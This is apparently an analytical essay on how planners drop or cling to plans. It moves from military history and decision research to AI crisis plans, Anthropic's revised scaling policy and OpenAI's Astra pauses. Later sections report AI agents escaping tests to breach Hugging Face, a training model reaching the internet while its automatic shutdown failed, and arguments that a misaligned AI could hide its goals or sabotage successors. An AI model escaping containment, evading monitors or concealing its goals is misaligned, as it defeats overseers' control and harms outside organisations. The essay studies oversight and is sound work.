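In a premortem, planners imagine that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or uncertain, and in either the past or the future. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for events they were told were certain. Whether the event was past or future made little difference. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, wrote in 2007 that the experiment had found that imagining an event has already happened makes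 people 30 per cent better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes, but the experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct. The participants also had no plan of their own to defend or change.

In a 2010 study closer to real use, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered people's confidence in it more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and nobody knew whether the plan would have worked.

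A premortem should help with detailed plans, in which many small risks add up to a large one, because listing the ways to fail makes the total harder to miss. But a disaster that is easy to imagine is not always likely. Leigh-Mallory could picture the destruction of the American airborne divisions in detail, and he wrongly expected it to happen.

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate, a person appointed to argue against a plan, than when they relied only on an expert's recommendation. But an appointed critic seems less useful than a sincere one. In a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their preference. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues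 found that arguing with an appointed critic could lead people to think up more arguments for their original view.

People know that a devil's advocate may not believe what he says, and a commander can feel he has considered the objections just by hearing them. Before Market Garden, letting Major General Gale voice his real doubts would have been more useful than asking someone else to pretend to share them.

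After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a department to challenge its prevailing estimates. The department still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. Nobody outside the service can count the mistakes it prevented, so one failure does not prove that it was useless. But a critic who must always object will raise many false alarms, and people stop listening to someone who does that, as Betts observed of Elazar.

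### Comparing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts try to make the comparison more systematic. The CIA officer Richards Heuer devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. He marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop him from gathering support for the explanation he already prefers.

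But a mark of "consistent" doesn't show how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. The failed raids before the Somme were consistent with both intact German defences and inexperienced raiders, so they would count for little in a simple grid. If a raid fails 60 per cent of the time against intact defences and 20 per cent of the time against wrecked ones, a single failure should triple the odds that the defences are intact.

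In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a trial in which they randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not. The correct probabilities for the task were known, so the researchers could measure errors. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

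In a related 2018 paper, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used no particular method were slightly more accurate than those who used this one. Accuracy improved far more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the error by 61 per cent. Averaging helps less if everyone has heard the same optimistic briefing, as the airborne staffs had before Arnhem.

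In the experiment on the explosion aboard the USS *Iowa*, Heuer's method reduced bias among participants without experience in intelligence analysis but not among those who had it, according to a 2008 paper by Paul Lehner and colleagues. The people most likely to use the method in a war may therefore benefit least from it.

### Decision points, branches and red teams

Modern military staffs combine several of these ideas. Under American doctrine, planners are supposed to mark decision points, list what the commander will need to know at each one and prepare branch plans. The staff then assigns patrols, aircraft or other sources to look for that information in particular places. The commander is more likely to consider a warning because he asked for the information before knowing what it would show.

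The case for stop rules rests mainly on common sense and on historical examples such as Sea Lion. Good planning doesn't help if commanders remove the decision point, as X Corps did before the Somme, or if the information needed for the decision can only arrive after it. A branch plan also needs its own troops and supplies, because without them it is almost useless when the warning comes.

Most decision points resemble Hamburg's plan to think again, because they prompt a decision instead of dictating one. The commander can persist when that is justified, but can also explain the bad news away. Staffs could make some decision points stricter by agreeing that a particular report will stop the attack unless a more senior commander orders it to continue.

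A red team challenges a plan from outside the planning staff, often by playing the enemy. The US Army opened a school for red teams at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Much of the evidence for red teams comes from exercises, where sponsors can limit what the red team does. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy commander and sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The directors restored the ships and later restricted what he could do, and he stepped down in protest. Restoring the fleet was reasonable, because thousands of troops still had training to complete. Restricting him was harder to defend if the exercise was also meant to test American ideas about how to fight.

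An overruled war game is not always a missed warning. Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese naval officer, wrote after the war that Admiral Matome Ugaki had reduced the number of hits on Japanese carriers from nine to three in a game before the battle of Midway in 1942. His ruling became notorious because the Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the battle. But the hits in the game came from land-based bombers, and in the battle the land-based aircraft from Midway did not hit any carriers. Dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. Ugaki may have been right about the land-based bombers and still have failed to prepare for the American carriers.

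Red teams can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, make its own estimate of Soviet strategy. The panel's members already thought the agency underestimated the Soviet threat. Their estimate was much more alarming than the agency's, and some of its claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. A commander should therefore judge a red team's argument by its evidence, as with any other warning.

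The table sets out the evidence for each remedy and the main way it has failed or could fail.

| Remedy | Evidence for it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained stop rule with a ready alternative | A couple of airlines reported nearly full compliance to Blajev and Curtis | Across the industry, crews land from about 97 per cent of unstable approaches |
| Personal plan to switch on a cue | Henderson and colleagues found that more people gave up a failing strategy, especially under time pressure | People also switched when results had been improving |
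| Personal plan to think again on a cue | It helped when results had been getting worse | Time pressure did not strengthen it as it did the plan to switch |
| Fixed budget | People tend to stop when they have spent it | They may abandon projects worth finishing |
| Closer monitoring or a new decision-maker | McNamara and colleagues found less escalation in bank lending | Some lenders resisted downgrading borrowers and lent them more |
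| Premortem | It lowers confidence more than ordinary criticism | The trials described here did not show that it leads to better plans |
| Devil's advocate | Decisions are better than when people simply follow an expert | Sincere dissent works better, and an appointed critic can harden the original view |
| Comparison of hypotheses | It reduced bias among people without intelligence experience | Trained analysts skipped steps and may have made more errors |
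| Decision points and branch plans | Historical cases such as Sea Lion | Planners remove the decision point or leave the branch without resources |
| Red team | Exercises have exposed weaknesses in plans | Sponsors restrict it, or its members bring their own bias |

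## Plans for an AI crisis and the argument that they could lock in

An airline crew knows that it will have to decide whether to land, and roughly when, but people who plan for an AI crisis disagree about whether any such moment of decision will come.

### Whether there will be a crunch period

Hadshar's *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) starts from all the decisions that will affect how transformative AI turns out, which vary in importance and in how easily people can influence them. In a crunch period, which many writers on AI call "crunch time", the important decisions would fall close together, but Hadshar does not assume this will happen. The most important decisions may already be in the past, or people may lose influence gradually as AI systems take over. There may also be several bursts of decisions, coming at different times for officials in Washington and for researchers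 at AI companies.

If a crunch comes, the people in it may not recognise it. The key information might be secret inside one company, and Hadshar had seen no work on which signs would show that a crunch was starting. In her example, someone's estimate of the chance that the crunch has begun could jump from 5 to 65 per cent, or it could hover around 48 per cent indefinitely. A plan that takes effect when the crunch begins is useful only in the first case.

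The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, expects a very short crunch. It argues that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation will help build the next, and progress will speed up sharply. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, the leading American company has perhaps weeks to decide whether to hand its computers to a superhuman AI researcher that its staff do not understand. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might sabotage the development of its successors. If the system is safe, waiting would waste the company's lead over China and forgo the research the system could have done.

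*Slowing AI*, a short post on the same subject, suggests that time is probably worth more during a crunch than before it. By then, better models will be able to help with safety research, and people will have a clearer idea of the kind of system they have to make safe. But the post adds that many of these advantages depend on whether people realise they are near the end.

Others expect slower change. Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap is unlikely. The AI Futures Project also expects a smooth acceleration over months or years, but says its members disagree strongly about the details. A crunch lasting years would leave time to write new plans, but one lasting weeks would not. Hadshar therefore favours "plans in drawers", prepared responses to particular events that could happen with or without a crunch.

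### What each kind of plan fixes in advance

Some plans are playbooks, which mainly set priorities. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Joshua Clymer describes how a fictional developer called Magma should act as its systems become dangerous. He gives it rules of thumb for different stages instead of a timetable, and warns that nobody could follow the plan exactly. In the same month, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *What's the short timeline plan?* that there were too few detailed public plans for a world in which AI could replace a top researcher by 2027.

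The most detailed recent plan is in *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. Under its Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the authors, as wanting to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The authors call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on it, calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

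Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July. The two governments would ban runaway AI research by AI systems and make companies publish what they do in their main training centres. Several companies and countries would be allowed to catch up with the leaders, and the build-up of computing power would be reversible if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo compares this with four other courses:

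- Plan B slows down a little and sabotages Chinese projects.
- Plan C slows down by no more than a few months, so that the United States stays ahead.
- Plan D is an unrestrained race.
- Plan S shuts development down.

Plan A specifies far more than Clymer's playbook does, including who makes the deal, when they make it, and how capable AI may become before development pauses. But no government has agreed to follow it.

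An if-then commitment is narrower and more binding. A company publishes a specific trigger and how it will respond. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It listed the test results that would show a model was more dangerous, and the precautions without which it would not train or deploy that model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted similar policies over the next year. The policies are voluntary, and each company judges its own compliance. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that Anthropic had already retreated from one of its original commitments.

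The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that year, turned parts of this system into legal expectations under the EU's AI Act. Companies that follow the code must forecast when their models will reach the next level of risk (a signpost, in Dewar's terms) and share the forecast with the EU's AI Office.

Government emergency plans specify who acts after a particular event. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes such plans for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. A geopolitics division would prepare responses to the discovery of an unacceptable risk, the theft of the trained model, a rival reaching AGI, a threat of military action, and an attempt by insiders to seize power. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

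Two of these events could easily happen together: the discovery of an unacceptable risk, which is a reason to stop, and news of a rival's success, which would create pressure to go faster. A government with a separate plan for each would still have to decide which plan took priority. It might also not hear about the events in time. The European code partly addresses this by requiring companies to report serious incidents, such as a model copying itself out of their control, within days.

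### How a plan could lock in

The argument is that a plan for an AI crisis could lock in as people commit money, staff, computing power and their reputations to it. The plan rests on assumptions about how fast AI will advance, what warnings there will be and who will be in the lead. Evidence against those assumptions would then arrive during the crisis, when people have the least time to consider it and nobody has prepared an alternative.

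Plan A shows how quickly an assumption about the speed of AI progress can become doubtful. In the scenario, companies have not yet fully automated even programming in 2028, and the president elected that year makes the deal with China. But Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that this will happen before the new president takes office. He told 80,000 Hours that events would probably move a bit faster than in the scenario.

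The plan could also be wrong in the other direction. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished it had covered in more depth a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls or slows. Another, commenting on the plan's announcement, thought it assumed politicians would come to see AI mainly as a race with China and left out the chance that the American government would simply take over the companies.

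Military history supports this step of the argument well. Germany's 1914 war plan relied on a view of Russia that was about nine years old, and Market Garden relied on an estimate of German weakness that was out of date within weeks.

There is much weaker evidence that plans become harder to drop as more resources are committed to them. The Normandy plan took far longer to prepare than Market Garden but proved easier to change. Reputation may matter more than the amount of work. Nivelle had promised politicians a breakthrough, and a company that has publicly promised a particular safety measure may find it awkward to say that the measure no longer works.

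Plan A could also become physically harder to leave. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the plan would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, countries would race with up to 10,000 times the computing power they had when they signed it. The value of the best alternative, *A* in the decision rule, would therefore fall every year the deal lasted. Even unbiased governments might then be right to stay in a deal that was working badly.

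The AI Futures Project's answer is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. Each side might hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres, or the Americans might build in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada, where a rival could destroy the buildings without starting a world war. This is a hedging action in Dewar's sense, but it introduces new assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader, Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if Canada had been chosen as an easy target. Mowshowitz thinks this part of the problem is not especially hard if the economics work.

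There is better evidence that late warnings have less effect. The crews near Dallas were much more likely to fly into storms close to the airport than farther out, although turning aside there also had greater drawbacks.

Warnings about AI might also be harder to interpret than most military reports. Kokotajlo argues that a capable system with the wrong goals could understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. A good test result would then be almost as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, so it should hardly change estimates of the system's safety. A company that had planned to continue if its test results were good would be relying on very weak evidence.

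The lack of an alternative has the clearest military precedent, since Moltke had no eastern plan in 1914. The AI plans are similarly lopsided. In a follow-up post on further research, the AI Futures Project says nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Its own versions of Plans B, C and D are much shorter. If a president wanted to act quickly, the most detailed plan would have an advantage even if its assumptions no longer held.

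Writers on AI have made parts of this argument, but the sunk-cost part is an inference from other fields. Krier comes closest to the general worry. He says that scenarios fix some assumptions in time, that their detail can make them look more coherent than they are, and that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. He prefers government strategies that keep many options open. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks modern methods cannot safely produce superintelligence, doubts that people following Plan A would heed evidence telling them to back off. He expects them to "push through", which would mean discounting warnings and perhaps escalating their commitment. Davidson's point is about structural lock-in.

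None of these three arguments depends on people sticking to a plan because of what they have already put into it. AI planners may still do that, but the battles and experiments are only modest evidence for it. There is a stronger case that they would explain away bad news or have no second plan.

### A plan for a year when there are three months

Suppose an AI developer expects a year to pass between the point when its models do most of its research and the first system it could not reliably control. It plans to spend four months building ways to monitor the models, five months studying whether their goals are the intended ones, and three months on outside review and talks with the government. When the models begin doing most of the research, they are improving so fast that the evidence points to three months instead of a year.

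If the company keeps to its schedule, it will reach the dangerous system with its monitoring unfinished and no outside review, because the review was scheduled last. It also cannot do everything four times as fast. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, even with help from AI. The work may require developers to stop several times, reassess and redo some training. With only three months, the company would need a different plan. It might restrict what the models can do, stop training more capable ones, and bring in reviewers and officials in the first week.

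The table gives invented values for each course, on the same kind of scale as the decision rule and with the remaining costs included.

| Course | A year remains | Three months remain |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long plan | 100 | −60 |
| Short plan, prepared in advance | 40 | 20 |
| Short plan, improvised | 20 | −20 |

The short plan is worth less if there is really a year, because the company will have needlessly stopped its work and perhaps lost its lead.

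Suppose the company initially put the chance of having only three months at 20 per cent. The year-long plan was then worth 80 − 12 = 68 and the prepared short plan 32 + 4 = 36, so adopting the year-long plan was reasonable. The new evidence is four times as likely if three months remain as if a year does, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. The year-long plan is now worth 50 − 30 = 20, the prepared short plan 20 + 10 = 30 and the improvised one 10 − 10 = 0.

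The company should therefore switch if it has prepared the short plan. Otherwise it should continue with the year-long plan, even though it believes the warning and thinks that plan has an even chance of failing. Continuing would then be both structural lock-in and justified persistence.

Now suppose that the company has a short plan, but its managers treat the evidence as only twice as likely if three months remain as it would be otherwise. They put the chance of three months at one in three and value the year-long plan at about 47 and the short plan at about 33, so they keep the year-long plan. This is a discounted warning, because their estimate has moved in the right direction but is still below about 43 per cent, the point at which switching becomes better.

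They could wait a month for clearer evidence, but that would use up a twelfth of the time if a year remains and a third of it if three months remain. Suppose the delay would cut the value of the year-long plan from 100 to 95 if a year remains, and that of the short plan from 20 to −30 if three months remain. If the extra month were certain to settle the question correctly, waiting would be worth 32.5, slightly more than the 30 from switching at once. If it gave the wrong answer one time in five, waiting would be worth only 24. A company that always waits for better evidence will tend to follow its original plan by default.

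### Replies to the lock-in argument

A plan on paper is easier to drop than one for which an army has spent months hauling shells to the front. By the time of the podcast, less than three weeks after Plan A came out, Kokotajlo thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. According to Lawfare's introduction to another interview, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide on a consultancy's website, reports that the plan's list of changes showed revisions as late as 23 September.

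This reply is convincing for a document nobody has adopted, but less convincing once a company has hired staff and published promises. An if-then commitment is supposed to be hard to drop, since otherwise it would mean little. Even an unadopted plan can influence how its readers interpret later events, as the army analysts' first opinions did.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan allows far more trial and error than the status quo, because it gives companies and regulators ten extra years to experiment. It compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which it says soon diverged from reality, as the planners had known they would. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the Allies knew what purpose each part of their plan served and could therefore change parts of it. But a reader replied that forcing companies to publish their research would be a very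 large change at the start. It would also be hard to undo, since Plan A's own proponents point out that nobody can make the world forget an algorithm.

A co-author of Plan A told another reader that total transparency was not a "load-bearing" part of the plan, and that weaker rules could replace it. Dewar wanted planners to draw this distinction between load-bearing parts and the rest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, similarly thinks Plan A would still do some good if governments carried it out partly or badly, since verification and strong transparency would help a lot. Others are less sure that the plan is flexible enough. Mowshowitz quotes Tyler John, who wanted "more nimble plans".

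A second reply is that too little planning may be the larger danger. Kokotajlo expects people to muddle through, but he thinks their chance of success depends heavily on how many possibilities they have thought through beforehand. His slogan is "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." The AI Futures Project warns that during a crunch, a company's security might be so tight that outside experts could no longer help it. It also argues that the government would be unlikely to respond well if the president first heard about a superhuman AI researcher in a midnight phone call. A reader of the project's announcement added that a workable plan has to be ready in case the political will for one suddenly appears.

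Late or hurried planning did harm at both the Somme and Arnhem, so the military cases support this reply more than the popular picture of the Somme would suggest. But they do not support putting all the effort into one plan, as the German General Staff had done by 1914.

For AI, this favours several short plans for different events over a single long one. Similarly, Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios, from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, and recommends that policymakers test each policy against all of them. A measure that helps in most scenarios, such as a reliable way for companies to warn governments, depends less on any one forecast. However, a measure chosen because it is tolerable in every scenario may be too weak for the worst one.

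The third reply is that rules made early may be fairer. The AI Futures Project borrows from political philosophy the idea of a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Companies do not yet know exactly which policies will benefit them in a crisis, so the group expects them to make more public-spirited plans now than they would later. Once AGI was close, a company's value might rise so much that its executives and shareholders would have a strong financial reason not to pause. Planning early could also allow time to consult Congress and the public. Otherwise, a few executives and officials might decide on their own how much risk everyone else should run.

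But the veil-of-ignorance argument is weaker when companies already know their positions. The leading companies know that they lead, so they can guess that a rule against training the most powerful models would hurt them more than their smaller rivals. The argument is stronger for questions nobody can yet answer, such as which company will first find that its model has deceived it.

The AI Futures Project also hopes for some lock-in. It expects the European code to lose much of its force in a crisis, when companies may care little about fines or European customers. But it thinks some of the measures companies took to comply, such as safety teams, security controls and detailed risk studies, would survive because companies would have no reason to discard them. This persistence would be justified, since the work would already be done and keeping it would take little effort.

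This third reply conflicts with the others. The AI Futures Project wants companies to leave their plans open to revision as they learn more, which makes it easier to drop a false assumption. But an early rule is fairer only if the company cannot rewrite it once it knows what the rule would make it give up. Executives who want to relax a safety requirement can usually find some new evidence to cite, and some of it may be good. The group suggests that a company should at least have a safety officer it must consult before any risky deployment. If executives only have to consult the officer, though, the officer could not stop them, just as Haig's doubters could not stop him. A stronger arrangement would let a company change its plan when a stated assumption failed, but only with the agreement of someone who gained nothing from going faster.

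## How AI developers treated their own plans in 2026

In 2026, two companies had to apply their own plans for dangerous AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its plan in February, before any of its models had reached the highest levels. In August, a model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached the most serious level in OpenAI's plan. Both companies also stopped and restarted work after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Either company could have stuck to a plan or a release date despite bad news. But a company can also make the opposite mistake by dropping a sound commitment because it has become expensive.

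### Evidence named in advance

An outsider who doubts a company's reason for changing its plan can check whether the change responded to evidence the company had named in advance. Suppose a company writes in January that it will stop relying on a safety test if two outside laboratories cannot reproduce the results. If both fail in May and the company drops the test in June, it has done what it said it would do. Suppose instead that it drops the test a week before the test would have delayed a product, citing new faults found by its own staff. An outsider can't tell whether the faults or the delay mattered more to the decision.

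Passing the test is stronger evidence that a change was justified than failing it is that the change was merely convenient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider initially considers the two equally likely, and that companies name the evidence beforehand in half of the justified cases and a tenth of the convenient ones. A change that passes the test then has an 83 per cent chance of being justified. One that fails still has a 36 per cent chance, because honest planners can't foresee everything.

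A pass means little if the trigger was vague or if, as with Nivelle's promise, the company alone decides whether the trigger has occurred. A company loses time and money when it stops its own training, so convenience rarely explains a stop but can easily explain a restart. A company that writes its conditions for resuming only after it has stopped can choose ones it expects to meet by the date it wants to restart.

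### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

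On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer contained the pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally hoped that the policy would make its own staff build safeguards in time and that rivals would copy it. It had also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company to provide alone.

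The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic put the level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025, and its main rivals had already adopted similar policies. The other two hopes did not come true. Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states, which called the necessary standard "currently not possible".

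These reasons do not all support the same change. When nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company could still pause, and Anthropic says it added the safeguards as a precaution in such cases. Ambiguity is therefore a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but not to remove the pause. The main argument for removing it is that a company that stops alone bears all the losses while its rivals carry on. Those losses were still mostly in the future, since Anthropic says it had met level 3 at a reasonable expense.

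The change only partly passes the test. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones, so the condition was named in advance. But Anthropic counted its rivals' adoption of similar policies as a success, and it did not claim in the announcement that they had broken them.

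People also disagree about what the plan had been. Even according to the defence, it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance. Under a copy of the post on LessWrong, a commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him this more than a dozen times and had said he should hold the company to it. People who relied on such conversations believed the plan was firmer than its written version.

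In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the revision the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. But he credits the company for admitting this openly, which he thinks is much better than quietly changing the policy just before a release. Anthropic dropped a commitment because keeping it was about to become burdensome, but it did so before any particular model depended on the decision.

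In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it would grade in public. The goals are not binding, but outsiders can track them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal from February was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways past its safeguards that would match everything participants in its public reward scheme had found. Anthropic says it reached that goal on 6 October. The company assessed its own result, but keeping the dated original wording prevents it from quietly lowering the target.

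### Astra and the halt clause

OpenAI's equivalent plan was its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the company's leaders would decide, and a committee of the board would oversee them.

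When OpenAI published the new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had not worked out the safeguards for models at the Critical level. It expected to update the document before any model reached that level. The framework therefore required OpenAI to stop development at Critical but did not specify which safeguards would allow it to resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the new version, noted this gap.

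On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had probably carried out the attack during a test, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not watch every run in which a model used tools. It later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, that system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay overstates how well a monitor would work live, because its designers already know what happened,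 but even a much later alert would have come before the breach.

The second warning came from OpenAI's tests of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. After a few days of testing, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability.

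This is a clear pass. OpenAI had named the evidence more than a year earlier, and it acted within a day of deciding that the evidence might have arrived, without waiting for proof. But the stop was partial, because Astra work that met the new controls continued.

On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the activity it watched. OpenAI also said it would change the Preparedness Framework, which it had expected to do before a model reached this point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)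 notes that the rewrite came as models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in the document, most of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI's explanations for the pause are not fully consistent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Two weeks later, it said the pause followed the incident and allowed it to harden its systems. The difference matters for the test because the framework listed the Critical threshold as a reason to stop, but not a break-in by a model in testing. Both the threshold and the break-in probably contributed to the pause.

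### The restart and the release

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement about Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and said the safeguards were good enough for release. The first release, to selected customers, was on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

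The release did not break the framework, which allows a Critical model to go on sale if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and published some encouraging test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations designed after the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

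The results that would have kept Astra off the market are harder to identify. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but OpenAI's September post gave scores without the thresholds. OpenAI also wrote the new security requirements after the pause began. The restart therefore fails the test that the halt passed. The halt clause made this likely because it required OpenAI only to specify suitable safeguards, and a company that wants to resume has a strong incentive to specify them quickly.

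Commercial pressure could explain the speed, but so could competence, as OpenAI had moved many people and a lot of computing power onto the problem. It is less likely that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival. Its framework allowed this if the rival had released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI had to say so publicly, and it did not do so in its posts about Astra.

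On 20 September, 23 days into the new requirements, a model in training got round them by using a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert.

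In August OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert was in that class, the teams took five times as long as the rule allowed. It may have ranked lower, since OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the upgrades after Hugging Face were insufficient.

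### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI responded more strongly to this incident, although it was smaller. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and said it would start a new training run instead of resuming the affected one. Its decision not to resume the run is good evidence against sunk-cost bias, although the run was only one of many.

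*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the stoppage at 11 days, which fits the restart on 1 October. After July, OpenAI had cut many of its research systems' internet connections but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. It used the stoppage to check its assumption that these were safe. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents OpenAI had told to look for ways out found vulnerabilities in almost every one of the services. OpenAI then banned internet access during the training of its most advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

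This revision was justified, because a planning assumption had failed and OpenAI changed the part of the plan that rested on it. But it makes the August restart look premature, because OpenAI had also tested its defences during the first pause, and the remaining connections were the obvious thing to test.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a decision from the same weeks. OpenAI called off the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests. The company had singled out this quality on 1 September, when it presented the original Astra as its best-behaved model. It had thus named the relevant kind of evidence in advance, but had not published a pass mark.

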